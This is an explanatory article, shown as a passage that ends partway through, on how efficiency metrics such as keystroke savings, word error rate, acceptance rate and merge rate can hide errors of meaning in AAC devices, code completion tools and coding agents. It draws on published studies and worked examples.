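# Efficiency metrics that hide errors of meaning in human-AI assistance

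## What keystroke savings and acceptance rates count, and what they leave out

Predictive keyboards, communication aids for people who cannot speak, code completion tools and coding agents all write text or code on a person's behalf. Researchers and companies mostly evaluate them with efficiency metrics, such as how much typing a tool saves or how often users accept its suggestions. These metrics are easy to collect, and they track things users care about. But none directly measures whether the text matches what the user meant or the code does what the user wanted. A tool's scores can therefore improve while its users end up with more output they did not intend.

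### Why speed matters

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) means the tools and methods that people use when they cannot rely on natural speech. With an eye-gaze keyboard, for example, the user looks at letters on a screen and a synthetic voice speaks the finished sentence. People who cannot point at letters directly often use scanning instead. *Telling tales*, an article on the design of AAC technology, describes how the software highlights one row of items after another until the user presses a switch, perhaps with the head, and then steps through that row until a second press picks an item.

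*It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) puts spoken conversation at over 150 words per minute and some text-based AAC at about 2, the rate for people with the most limited movement. Koester and Arthanat, in *Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments*, pooled 39 articles and found average rates of 1.7 words per minute for scanning, 4.2 for an on-screen keyboard used with a cursor, and 12.5 for a physical keyboard. Rates for scanning ranged from about 0.5 to 6.5. At 2 words per minute, counting five characters as a word, "I do not want to go home" takes nearly two and a half minutes, by which time the conversation has probably moved on.

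Saving keystrokes meets a real need, because typing takes effort as well as time. In *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024) identify eye fatigue and the time that many keystrokes take as a major bottleneck for people who type by gaze. In *Evaluating Word Prediction*, Trnka and McCoy (2008) write that fewer key presses raise the rate of communication and leave a person less tired after a day of typing.

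Most programmers have no trouble typing, but the prospect of getting more done attracts them to AI tools. A code completion tool such as GitHub Copilot suggests the next stretch of a program as the programmer works, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. A coding agent does more of the work. The user describes a task, and the agent edits the project's files and often submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer merges or closes. In each case, the more the tool supplies, the more of the result is a guess about what the user meant.

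### Words per minute and keystroke savings

The usual unit of typing speed is words per minute, where a "word" is any five characters, spaces included. Wobbrock (2007), in *Measures of Text Entry Performance*, gives the formula:

words per minute = (*T* − 1) / *S* × 60 / 5

Here *T* is the number of characters in the finished text and *S* is the number of seconds from the first character to the last. The formula subtracts 1 from *T* because timing starts only when the first character appears. *A Note on Calculating Text Entry Speed* (MacKenzie, 2002) gives the example of a 43-character phrase entered in 20 seconds, for a speed of 42/20 × 12 = 25.2 words per minute. Because the calculation uses only length and time, any other 43 characters entered in 20 seconds would also score 25.2.

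Keystroke savings are the percentage by which assistance cuts the key presses or selections needed to enter a text:

keystroke savings = (*K*<sub>full</sub> − *K*<sub>assisted</sub>) / *K*<sub>full</sub> × 100%

*K*<sub>full</sub> is the number of keystrokes needed to type every character, and *K*<sub>assisted</sub> is the number needed with the tool's help. Both depend on what researchers decide to count as a keystroke. Trnka and McCoy left out most punctuation, because AAC users seldom type it in conversation, but they included the "speak key" that voices the finished utterance. Including that key lowered savings by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points. Cai and colleagues counted every selection from a list of suggestions and every click needed to reach the tool's special modes, so a tool could not look efficient by replacing typing with menus.

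A companion measure, keystrokes per character, shows how the saving comes about. In an example from *KSPC (Keystrokes per Character) as a Characteristic of Text Entry Techniques* (MacKenzie, 2002), a user who wants "vegetable" taps *v*, *e* and *g*, then taps the word, which is third in a list of five. The tool adds the space, so four taps produce ten characters. That is 0.4 keystrokes per character, or a 60% saving. Tapping the next word in the list, "vegetarian", by mistake also takes four taps.

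MacKenzie designed the measure so that researchers could compare text entry methods before building and testing them, and it works well for that purpose. Researchers still use keystroke savings for similar reasons. Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, used them to compare their best language model with an older statistical one and found a gain of 5.5 percentage points.

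There are two reasons to doubt Trnka and McCoy's claim that a system with higher savings "will benefit a user more in practice". First, people often save fewer keystrokes than they could, as Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson (2025) point out in *What I Think about When I Type about Talking*. Second, and more important here, the standard calculation starts from a known text and assumes a user who never errs and who picks the right word as soon as it appears, so every saved keystroke leads to the right text. A real person may pick the wrong suggestion, and the calculation will still count the keystrokes as saved.

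### Comparing the output with what the user meant

The intended message is what the user meant to say or have done. Nobody can observe it directly, so studies usually replace it with a fixed reference text. In a typical laboratory study, participants copy a phrase from the screen. Wobbrock explains that copying is preferred because people who compose their own text spend time thinking, which is hard to separate from typing time.

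Once there is a reference, word error rate gives the distance from it. The measure comes from speech recognition:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

The numerator is the smallest number of such edits needed to turn the output into the reference, and every edit counts equally. In an example from *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), a speaker says "Patrick", and a system that writes "playing" gets the same score as one that writes "Patricia".

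An invented example shows how these measures can mislead together. An AAC user means to say "I do not want to go home", which takes 24 keystrokes to type. The user types "go home", which takes 7 keystrokes, and then selects the tool's suggestion, "I want to go home", so the device says the opposite of what the user meant. That is 8 actions, so keystroke savings are (24 − 8)/24, or 67%. Two of the seven reference words are missing, so the word error rate is 2/7, or 0.29.

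Suppose the tool had offered "I don't wish to go home" for the same 8 actions. The meaning survives, but the word error rate is worse: "do" has become "don't", "not" has gone and "want" has become "wish", which makes 3/7, or 0.43. (Simulations of AAC sometimes treat any sentence below a set word error rate as close enough, and in one case the threshold was 0.65, which would let both sentences through.)

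The wrong sentence also scores higher on speed. If every action takes two seconds, typing the full message gives 6 words per minute and the shortcut gives 13.7. Wobbrock describes an adjusted speed, meant to penalise errors left in the text, that multiplies words per minute by 1 − *U*, where *U* is the proportion of characters in error. Seven of the 24 characters are missing here, so the adjusted speed is 13.7 × 17/24, or 9.7. The reversed sentence still scores about 60% higher than the correct one.

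### Slips, paraphrases and errors of meaning

The mistake in "I want to go home" is an error of meaning, which is a difference between output and intent that changes what is said or done, however fluent the output and however few words differ. Errors of meaning are easy to confuse with typing slips, which are mistakes in pressing keys and may or may not change the meaning. "I do not wnat to go home" looks careless but is clear. "I do now want to go home" has a one-key slip that reverses the message.

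| Output | Actions | Keystroke savings | Word error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I do not want to go home | 24 | 0% | 0 | as intended |
| I do not wnat to go home | 24 | 0% | 0.14 | clear despite the slip |
| I do now want to go home | 24 | 0% | 0.14 | reversed |
| I want to go home | 8 | 67% | 0.29 | reversed |
| I don't wish to go home | 8 | 67% | 0.43 | kept |

Assistance can turn a harmless misspelling into an error of meaning. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025) studied tools for people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. One participant typed "I fel hapy for baseball", which most readers would understand. The system offered "feel" or "fall" as corrections for "fel", and she complained that she meant "feel", not "fall". If she had picked "fall", the word would have been spelled correctly, but the sentence would no longer have said what she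 meant.

Paraphrases, by contrast, change the words but keep the meaning. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) counts "Something on those lines" in place of "Something along those lines" as a substitution that keeps the meaning. Frisch and colleagues note that users sometimes care a great deal about the exact wording and sometimes only want to get the gist across. A paraphrase that works for asking someone to open a window might not work for a wedding speech.

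Real systems produce the same mismatches as the invented example. *Who Spoke What When?* (Tawara, Cornell and colleagues, 2026) lists outputs from leading systems in a speech recognition challenge. One turned "yeah that is a mat" into "yeah that is a lot", for a word error rate of 0.20. Another turned "it is lovely" into "it is not", for 0.33. A harmless rewording of "or maybe like a slogan" as "that could be like a slogan" scored 0.60, the worst of the three. Tawara and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the mismatch, so the examples do not show how common it is. They also compared a separate selection of transcription systems on three sets of recordings, and over whole recordings, scores based on similarity of meaning generally followed word error rate. Word error rate is weakest on single messages, which are what listeners hear in AAC.

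Word error rate is an even weaker sign of changed meaning in longer texts, because one missing word counts for less. In a flight booking example from *SITAR* (2026), deleting "not" changes which flight the speaker has chosen, but the word error rate is only 0.05. Some researchers count such errors separately. For example, *Beyond WER* (2026), an evaluation of software that transcribes medical consultations, measures the rate of negation errors, such as "fever" in place of "no fever".

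### Acceptance rate

Reference texts suit code poorly, because a programmer could complete the same function in many acceptable ways. Developers of code completion tools therefore turned to the users themselves. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, define the measure in the way that has become usual:

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted / suggestions shown × 100%

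In one study, the acceptance rate was 27% for GitHub Copilot, compared with 10% in earlier trials of another tool, IntelliCode Compose. The researchers caution that the gap may come from the kinds of suggestion each tool makes or from the design of the interface. The measure is still useful because it needs no reference text, comes from people doing their own work, and correlates with how productive programmers say they feel.

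However, the records show what users did, not how they judged the suggestions. GitHub, the company behind Copilot, also publishes a broader count of acceptances that covers chat as well as suggestions in the editor. It includes clicks on the Copy button beside a block of code but leaves out copying the same block with Ctrl+C. If a user clicks Copy to look at the code more closely, that counts as an acceptance.

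GitHub's advice to customers reads more into the number. According to its guide to the metrics, a rising acceptance rate "suggests increasing trust and usefulness". It may. To see when it does not, split the suggestions into right ones and wrong ones. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, *a* the share of right suggestions that users accept, and *b* the share of wrong suggestions that users accept, then

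acceptance rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

and the wrong share of accepted output is (1 − *p*) × *b* divided by that total.

Two invented tools, A and B, are each right 40% of the time, and users accept 90% of each tool's right suggestions. They accept 10% of A's wrong suggestions and 30% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes look more convincing. Tool C in the table is right 60% of the time, and users accept 90% of its right suggestions and none of its wrong ones.

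| Per 100 suggestions | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 36 | 36 | 54 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Acceptance rate | 42% | 54% | 54% |
| Wrong share of accepted output | 14% | 33% | 0% |

B's acceptance rate is 12 points higher than A's, but the additional accepted suggestions are all wrong. B's users do trust it more, as the guide suggests, but they get no more correct code than A's users. B and C have the same acceptance rate, even though a third of the suggestions B's users accept are wrong and all those C's users accept are right. The acceptance rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Someone has to check which suggestions were right, because ordinary usage records don't include that information.

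Not every wrong suggestion that a user accepts is an unnoticed error, meaning an error of meaning that the user accepted without seeing it. Programmers sometimes take a flawed suggestion on purpose because fixing it is quicker than starting from nothing. Ziegler and colleagues tried to get at this with what amounts to a measure of retention:

retention = accepted suggestions still in place, unedited, after a set time / suggestions accepted × 100%

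One study of code completion measured how many accepted suggestions remained unchanged at intervals from 30 seconds to 10 minutes, with a second, looser count that allowed changes to less than a third of the text. The researchers reasoned that a suggestion the programmer later deletes wastes time both in reading and in removal. Retention does separate the suggestions people regret from the ones they keep, but it can't identify errors that programmers don't notice, because those errors stay in the file and are counted as successes.

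### Merge rate

For coding agents, the nearest equivalent of acceptance is the merge rate:

merge rate = pull requests merged / pull requests submitted × 100%

An agent's merge rate depends on whether open pull requests are included in the denominator. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Maintainers had merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6%, and 6.9% were still open. Counting only the merged and closed requests would raise the merge rate to about 77%. The difference is larger for agents with many requests still open, such as Copilot, whose merge rate was 43.0%.

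Since announcing the figure in *Pull request throughput and time to merge available in Copilot usage metrics* (2026), GitHub has reported to business customers how many pull requests created by its own agent were merged. Its daily reports count each pull request once on the day it is created and once on the day it is merged. Dividing one day's merges by the same day's new pull requests therefore compares two different sets of pull requests.

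A merge doesn't necessarily mean that the code does what the requester wanted, though it seems like stronger evidence than a click on a suggestion because a maintainer is supposed to read the change first. The maintainer may not be the requester, and may judge whether the code suits the project without knowing what the requester wanted. A merge also doesn't show how closely anyone reviewed the change. OpenAI's Codex had the highest merge rate of the agents in the study, at 82.6%, and the median time to a decision was under an hour. The changes may have been small and easy, or maintainers may have approved them with little review, and the merge rate would be the same in either case.

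GitHub's guide is inconsistent about how far to rely on these numbers. It compares how many pull requests heavier and lighter Copilot users merge. It advises customers to use the comparison to support further investment if the heavier users merge more, but not to treat the figure as a standalone measure of productivity if they merge fewer. The guide does note that the two groups may differ in seniority or in the kind of work they do, but this caveat applies whichever group merges more.

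## Simulated users: how keystroke savings are calculated when nobody is typing

Published figures for keystroke savings often involve no typist at all. Researchers run a simulated user, a program that stands in for a person and follows fixed rules for typing and selecting. For word prediction, the procedure usually goes like this:

1. The program takes a sentence from a collection of test sentences and treats it as the intended message.
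2. The language model offers a short list of words, often five, before the simulated user types anything.
3. If the next word of the sentence is on the list, the simulated user selects it, which costs one keystroke and adds the following space.
4. If it isn't, the simulated user types the next correct letter and the model offers a new list.
5. At the end of the sentence, the program calculates the keystroke savings.

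The standard calculation of keystroke savings assumes a simulated typist that Trnka and McCoy call a "perfect" user. It always picks correctly because the program checks each choice against the finished sentence. Suppose the sentence is "I do not want to go home" and, after "I do", the model offers "now", "really" and "not". A hurried person might take "now", but the simulated user takes "not", or spells it out if it isn't on the list. A bad model therefore adds keystrokes but can't put a wrong word in the message, so errors of meaning can't occur in the test.

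Assuming a perfect user also affects smaller choices. In *Methods to integrate a language model with semantic information*, Wandmacher and Antoine (2008) removed a word from the suggestion list once the simulated user had passed it over. This does no harm to a perfect user, which passes over only wrong words, but a person who failed to notice "not" would have to type it in full. Wandmacher and Antoine's model also favoured words related to the topic so far, which raised savings on French newspaper text by at most about one percentage point. The model used meaning only to choose suggestions, and the score was still a count of keystrokes.

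### The most a tool could save

Trnka and McCoy wanted to know whether a saving of 60%, for example, was good, so they calculated the most that any tool could save. Even a perfect word predictor needs one keystroke to select each word and one more to speak the sentence. For "I do not want to go home", that makes 8 keystrokes instead of 25 (counting the speak key both times), a saving of 68%. A word completion tool, which waits for the first letter of a word before suggesting anything, needs two keystrokes per word. This sentence would then take 15 keystrokes, a saving of at most 40%. Trnka and McCoy call this maximum the theoretical limit. They also calculated a vocabulary limit, for a model that instantly predicts any word in its training data but requires the user to spell out all others.

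They then ran a simple statistical model on Switchboard, a collection of transcribed telephone conversations. With five predictions on the screen, word prediction saved 58.7% of keystrokes, compared with a vocabulary limit of 77.6% and a theoretical limit of 78.4%. The two limits are nearly the same, so unfamiliar words explain very little of the shortfall. Word completion saved 50.8% out of a possible 58.5% or so, so a better language model could have added little.

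In a separate comparison, the same type of model saved 48.9% of keystrokes on a collection of AAC emails. The vocabulary limit for those emails was 61.9% and the theoretical limit was 84.8%. Trnka and McCoy remark that saving 60% would be extraordinary on the emails but unremarkable on Switchboard.

This makes savings much easier to interpret, but only as a count of keystrokes. The 20 points between 58.7% and 78.4% on Switchboard are letters the simulated user had to type because the model was slow to predict the right word, and none of them represents a word that came out wrong.

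Newer language models save more keystrokes, but the savings are still calculated the same way. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, Gaines and Vertanen gave a "hypothetical perfect user" five word predictions at a time. Averaged over five sets of test sentences, an older statistical model saved 59.7% of keystrokes and their best language model saved 65.2%. They convert these savings into time for a person who uses an eye tracker and needs one second per selection. A sentence of average length would take about 40 seconds letter by letter, 16.0 seconds with the older model and 13.1 seconds with the new one. The calculation assumes no errors and no other delays, so it leaves out the time spent reading five suggestions after every selection.

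Who wrote the test sentences also matters. Crowd workers wrote several of the sets, inventing messages about meals, travel and the weather, while one set came from talks by an AAC user. When Gaines and Vertanen trained their model further on everyday conversation, savings rose on four of the five sets but fell from 63.1% to 62.7% on the AAC user's talks. The drop is small and comes from one person's prepared speeches. Still, the "intended message" in a simulation is whatever text the researchers could get, and they say that text from real AAC users is hard to obtain for practical, ethical and privacy reasons.

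### An ideal count of real typing

Keystroke savings can be calculated as if the user were perfect even when real people do the typing. *ChatBCI* (Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh, 2024) tested a keyboard that users operate by concentrating on flashing keys while electrodes record their brain's response. GPT-3.5 supplied the word suggestions. Seven volunteers without disabilities each made up a short sentence and copied it. The average keystroke saving was 53%, but the calculation left out mistakes, corrections and unnecessary selections.

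One volunteer made 25 selections to write "I want some water", which has 17 characters, and took longer than they did without suggestions. The reported keystroke saving for that sentence was 35%, because the calculation included only 11 of the selections. Counting every selection lowers the average saving for the seven volunteers from 53% to about 27%.

That lower figure somewhat understates the savings, because brain-controlled typing produces many wrong selections with or without suggestions. The volunteers needed 306 selections to write the same sentences letter by letter, against 117 with suggestions, a saving of 62%. So the idealised figure doesn't necessarily overstate the savings, but it doesn't describe what the volunteers did.

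Hong and colleagues also asked the volunteers to improvise a sentence beginning with "H", using as many of the suggestions as they could, and savings rose to 81%. The volunteers reported how many of their selections were mistakes, but they didn't have to express a particular thought, so almost any sensible suggestion would do. A person trying to tell a nurse where it hurts has much less freedom to follow the suggestions.

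### When a sentence is close enough

Whole-sentence suggestions are harder to simulate than single-word ones. A simulation can check whether the next word of a test sentence is on the list of suggestions, but a system that writes entire sentences will rarely reproduce the test sentence exactly. Researchers therefore need a rule for what counts as close enough, and that rule can accept a sentence with a different meaning.

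Kristensson, Lilley and colleagues (2020), in *A Design Engineering Approach for Quantitatively Exploring Context-Aware Sentence Retrieval*, simulated a device that suggests sentences its user has typed before. They used envelope analysis, an engineering method that varies each unknown over a range of values to see how much the result changes. Their simulated user had 500 stored sentences and saw the four best matches at a time. The device chose sentences partly by using labels for context, such as the place and the conversation partner.

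When the user wanted one of the stored sentences, the simulation required that exact sentence, so the savings didn't depend on any tolerance for changed wording. Keystroke savings reached about 96% when word prediction was right 80% of the time and both labels on each sentence were correct. Without labels, they were about 80%.

For new sentences, Kristensson and colleagues accepted any stored sentence whose word error rate fell below a threshold, and they had to raise the threshold to between 60% and 80% to save about half the keystrokes. They give "Can I go to school" as an example of a match that a user might find good enough for "I want to go to school". Its word error rate is 3/6, or 0.50. But "I do not want to go to school" needs only two insertions, for a word error rate of 0.33. Any threshold high enough to accept the request for permission will also accept the refusal, so choosing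 a better threshold can't solve the problem.

*KWickChat* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) applied the same kind of rule to a system that composes new sentences. The user types a few keywords, and the language model GPT-2 turns them into complete replies, drawing on the conversation so far and some facts about the user. The test conversations came from crowd workers playing invented characters. For each reply, a second language model picked out keywords, which the simulated user entered one at a time. After each keyword, KWickChat generated several sentences, and the simulated user stopped as soon as one of them had a word error rate of 0.65 or less compared with the original reply.

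With word prediction for the keywords, the saving was around 71%. The paper's conclusion gives 77% for the same threshold, with no explanation for the difference. Loosening the threshold increases the saving because the simulated user can stop after fewer keywords. But the model then has to guess more of the sentence, so the reply is less certain to match.

Shen and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.65 because the average word error rate of KWickChat's sentences levelled off at about that value when the model had many keywords. They took this as the best the model could do and reasoned that sentences within the threshold should be of reasonable quality. The standard for success therefore came from the model's own performance, and nobody had asked AAC users how much change they would put up with.

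Some of the paper's examples support the rule. In one, the reply comes from a stunt double who finds the work neat, fun and hard. Given only the keywords "fun" and "hard", KWickChat produced "that sounds like fun. it is hard to get enough of it", which has a word error rate of 0.83 and would fail. With five keywords, it produced "that is neat, i am a stunt double, its fun and hard", which has a rate of 0.50 and would pass.

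The threshold gives the wrong result for other examples. The reply "i am sorry to hear that. what happened" became "oh no. i am sorry to hear that." This passes at 0.56, even though the user's question is gone. A fairly faithful sentence about a bird that loves cheeseburgers fails at 0.75. Shen and colleagues don't label these examples as accepted or rejected, but the results follow from their threshold.

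### What the two judges rated

Word error rate doesn't accurately reflect similarity of meaning, so Shen and colleagues also asked two volunteers to compare KWickChat's sentences with the original replies. The volunteers rated 400 sentences, four for each of 100 exchanges, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Their ratings agreed closely, with a score of 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement.

Counting only the best of the four suggestions, the median rating was 4 from both judges, but there were many ratings of 1 across all 400 sentences. The researchers see this as a reason to show several suggestions, which is sensible because a user who reads all four will usually find a decent one. But the median of 4 applies to a user who reads all four and picks the best. Someone who is tired, or rushing to answer before the conversation moves on, may settle for another.

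The ratings also can't support the 71% saving. The simulated user accepted the first sentence that came within the threshold, but the judges rated a separate batch of suggestions that hadn't gone through that test. Nobody knows how they would have rated the sentences that produced the saving. Most of the low ratings went to suggestions for replies made of several loosely connected sentences, because the keywords don't show where one sentence ends and the next begins.

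An example conversation in the paper shows how a suggestion can use the right keywords and still be wrong. The user's profile mentions hunting and shooting a bow, and the keywords are "remodel", "bow" and "hunting". Two of the four suggestions include the words "i do not have a bow". A user who picked either one would save keystrokes but contradict their own profile.

### Requiring an exact match

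*Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses a much stricter test. The user types only the first letter of each word, so "Shall we head over to the water park" becomes "swhottwp". A language model then uses the conversation to suggest five full phrases. The simulation counts a success only if one of them matches the intended phrase exactly, apart from capital letters, spacing and final punctuation.

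When that happened, the savings were between 73% and 77%. These figures leave out every failure, so Cai and colleagues also calculated savings over all phrases. If *A* is the length of the abbreviation and *F* the length of the full phrase, then

savings after a success = (1 − *A*/*F*) × 100%

savings after a failure = (1 − (*A* + *F*)/*F*) × 100%

After a failure, the user has typed the abbreviation for nothing and has to enter the whole phrase letter by letter. For the water park question, which has 36 characters and an 8-letter abbreviation, a success saves 78% of keystrokes and a failure adds 22%. The model's closest suggestion was "head out to the water park", so this was a failure. Average savings over all phrases fell to between 20% and 49%, depending on the test set and on whether the model was given the previous turn of the conversation.

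Cai and colleagues call the lower figures extremely conservative, with some justification, because a real user could correct one word of a near miss, or at least use ordinary word prediction when starting again. Their test is still more demanding than KWickChat's, which records a failure as a saving of 0% and so ignores the wasted keywords.

Cai and colleagues' test counts every near-miss suggestion in this table as a failure. The column for the looser rule shows whether each one would pass KWickChat's threshold.

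| Source | Intended message | Suggestion | Word error rate | Within 0.65? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | i've a bird and she loves cheeseburgers like me, my favorite | i have a bird that loves cheeseburgers, i also like them | 0.75 | no | mostly kept |
| Shen and colleagues | i am sorry to hear that. what happened | oh no. i am sorry to hear that. | 0.56 | yes | question lost |
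| Cai and colleagues | my name is Rey | my name is robert | 0.25 | yes | wrong name |
| Cai and colleagues | the economy has been stagnant for a while now | the economy has been sluggish for a while now | 0.11 | yes | roughly kept |
| Cai and colleagues | the economy has been stagnant for a while now | the economy has been strong for a while now | 0.11 | yes | contradicted |

An exact match is safe but treats "sluggish" and "strong" as equally bad. The looser rule treats them as equally good.

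Cai and colleagues anticipated some reversals of meaning. Their scheme splits words at the apostrophe, so "can't" becomes "ct" rather than "c", which is the abbreviation for "can". But "I do not want to go home" and "I do now want to go home" still both become "idnwtgh", and only the conversation can help the model tell them apart. Cai and colleagues say the main risk of their approach is an expansion that seriously misrepresents the speaker, for example about a health problem. They suggest offering several options and asking the user to confirm one before the device speaks.

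In some tests, the simulated user hit neighbouring keys at random and got 13% of characters wrong. The share of replies for which the right phrase was among the five options then fell from 74% to 45%, or to 61% with a model trained on such errors. Even in these tests, the simulated user never chose the wrong phrase from the list.

That restraint lowers the savings considerably. In one test set of replies, with the previous turn as context, the right phrase was on the list 74% of the time and the keystroke saving over all phrases was 49%. A less careful user would take the right phrase when it was listed and the nearest alternative when it wasn't. This user would never have to start again, so the saving would be roughly 75%, about 26 points higher than the careful user's, assuming the list always contained something to take. But about a quarter of the messages would differ from what the user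 meant to say. Some of the differences would be harmless, such as "yes" for "yeah", while others would change the meaning, such as "strong" for "stagnant".

### Why researchers simulate first

Researchers have good reasons to start without real users. Many AAC users depend on their device for all their communication, and Shen and colleagues argue that it would be wrong to burden them with an unproven prototype. Kristensson and colleagues say that a device that learns from its user's own sentences may need up to six months of use before it becomes helpful, and they think it might be unethical to ask someone to switch devices for that long. Volunteers without disabilities are an imperfect substitute because they can't reproduce the involuntary movements that affect how some people type.

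Simulation is useful for comparing two language models on the same sentences, and for showing that an idea isn't worth building because even a perfect user would save little. Designers can also use envelope analysis to work out how accurate each part of a system has to be. For instance, Kristensson and colleagues found that their device would still save more than 70% of keystrokes if half of its context labels were wrong, so a developer needn't perfect the labelling first.

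The researchers are mostly careful not to claim more than this. Shen and colleagues decline to say whether KWickChat's replies are suitable, and they acknowledge the risk that it "puts words into people's mouths". Kristensson and colleagues point out that even the predicted speed gains have mostly failed to appear in studies of people with disabilities. One reason they give is that people must read the suggestions to find the one they want.

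Scoring meaning would improve offline tests, and in 2026 Frisch and colleagues proposed doing so with language models as judges or with embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers. This may be hard to do well. In KWickChat, all three embedding scores rated the simulated user's worst reply above its best. A better score would also correct only the rule for what counts as a match. If the simulated user always accepts a faithful sentence when one is available and starts again otherwise, its messages will still always be faithful.

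To study errors of meaning, researchers would have to let the simulated user sometimes accept a wrong sentence. They could treat the chance of this as an unknown in an envelope analysis and report the share of wrong messages alongside the savings. That would show how careless people can be before the errors outweigh the faster tool's benefits. Finding out how careful people are in practice would require experiments with them.

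## Laboratory experiments with typists and AAC users

Simulated users spend no time reading suggestions and never pick the wrong one. Laboratory experiments can measure how long real people take to read suggestions and how often they choose badly, although most are designed to measure only the time.

### Saved keystrokes and saved time

*Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption of Word Suggestions* (Roy, Berlioux and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1996 experiment in which word suggestions slowed down people with spinal cord injuries, even when they typed with a stick held in the mouth.

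*User Interaction with Word Prediction* (Trnka and colleagues, 2009) compared a basic prediction method with a more advanced one. According to Roy and colleagues, the advanced method made typing on an on-screen keyboard significantly faster. Participants also saved 93.6% of the keystrokes they could have saved with it, compared with 78.2% for the basic method. A better model offers larger savings, and users also take up more of them, seemingly because people give up on suggestions that are often wrong.

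That experiment didn't control how accurate the suggestions were, so Roy and colleagues ran one that did. They defined accuracy as the largest share of keystrokes the suggestions could save, and set it at 10%, 50% or 90% by holding back the right word until the participant had typed enough letters. Some people in the 10% group correctly felt that the system was avoiding the right word on purpose. Each of the 36 participants worked at one level of accuracy and copied 20 phrases on a computer, a tablet and a phone.

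At 90% accuracy, participants saved about 62% of keystrokes on the phone and 55% on the tablet, but only 15% on the computer, where they could already type quickly. At the two lower accuracy levels, they used only about 15% of the available savings. Most people typed more slowly than in an earlier test without suggestions. Only slow typists gained speed, and only when the suggestions were very accurate. Satisfaction nevertheless rose with accuracy, even on the computer, where the most accurate suggestions didn't make typing faster. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that suggestions save time.

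Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020), in *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed and Errors*, found a similar slowdown on phones. They analysed data from 150 people who each copied 30 short phrases. A word picked from the suggestions took about two seconds longer to enter than the average word. Part of this difference may be due to the words themselves, because people mostly used suggestions for slightly longer words, and perhaps for words they were unsure how to spell.

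Kristensson and Müllners (2021), in *Design and Analysis of Intelligent Text Entry Systems with Function Structure Models*, examined how the effect of suggestions on typing speed depends on the user's habits. They built a computational model of typing with suggestions and varied, for example, how many letters the user types before looking at the list. The model predicted a gain in speed only if the user typed at least two letters first, probably because looking earlier often takes time without turning up a useful suggestion. This result is a calculation that involved no typists, but it fits a 2016 experiment they review, in which the keyboard that showed suggestions most often was the slowest, even though it saved more keystrokes.

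### SpeakFaster

All these studies concern single-word suggestions, which save a few letters at best. SpeakFaster, a system from Cai and colleagues, suggests whole sentences. As in their earlier work, the user types only the first letter of each word, so "I saw him play in the bedroom" becomes "ishpitb". SpeakFaster adds two ways to fix the result when the system expands an abbreviation incorrectly.

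If none of the suggested phrases is right, the user can spell part of the sentence. They select one of the initials and begin typing that word, such as "bedr" for "bedroom", and the model offers five new phrases after each letter. If a phrase is wrong by only one word, the user can replace that word. If the closest phrase ends in "backyard", the user selects the phrase and then the wrong word, and a second model lists other words beginning with "b" that fit the sentence. If neither repair works, the user can still type the word in full.

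In an offline simulation with an ideal user, SpeakFaster saved 65.7% of keystrokes, compared with 48.2% for the word suggestions in Google's phone keyboard. That is 36% more savings, or 34% fewer keystrokes. The article's abstract gives a higher figure, "57% more motor actions" saved than with traditional predictive keyboards, but the results section reports a relative gain of 30–40%.

Cai and colleagues then tested the system with people. Nineteen volunteers who don't use AAC typed by hand on a tablet. Two men with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys muscle control, typed with their eyes. One took part in a laboratory study after about four hours of practice, and the other used the system in his everyday surroundings. Participants copied their side of a scripted dialogue, composed their own replies to an experimenter, or did both. Each test compared the system with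 a conventional keyboard that offered word suggestions.

| Participants | Messages | Speed with SpeakFaster | Keystroke savings | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 hand typists | copied | 13% faster, within the margin of error | up 56 points | no significant change |
| 19 hand typists | their own | 10% slower | up 45 points | not reported |
| Eye-gaze user, laboratory | copied | 61% faster | from 23% to 36% | from 0% to 15.4% |
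| Eye-gaze user, laboratory | his own | 46% faster, not significant | up, not significantly | not reported |
| Eye-gaze user, field | his own | 29% faster | from −14% to 32% | not reported |

The hand typists saved a very large number of keystrokes but were no faster overall. Choosing a phrase took them three to six times as long as pressing a key, and long phrases took more than twice as long to choose as short ones. They also typed each letter more slowly, presumably because they had to work out the abbreviation as they went.

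The eye-gaze user in the laboratory took even longer to choose, about 13 seconds per phrase when copying. But each of his key presses took between 3.5 and 5 seconds, so skipping some could save him much more time. An earlier version of the paper, *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication for Users with Severe Motor Impairments* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023), breaks the time down by word. SpeakFaster saved him 11.2 seconds of typing per word and added 5.2 seconds of reading, choosing and waiting. It saved the hand typists 1.4 seconds per word and added 1.7.

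The field result is harder to interpret. The man's usual speed of 8.1 words per minute came from six months of conversation with relatives and carers, when he pressed more keys than his messages had characters (hence the negative savings). His speed with SpeakFaster, 10.4 words per minute, came from 27 phrases in test dialogues with an experimenter. Short replies to an experimenter's questions may be quicker to write.

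### The errors in the copied messages

The eye-gaze user in the laboratory copied 18 messages with SpeakFaster, and six differed from the target text. He made no errors in the 12 messages he copied with his usual keyboard. Speech-language pathologists on the research team judged that four of the six errors were minor, perhaps a slip in grammar or idiom, and that two affected the meaning or made the message hard to understand.

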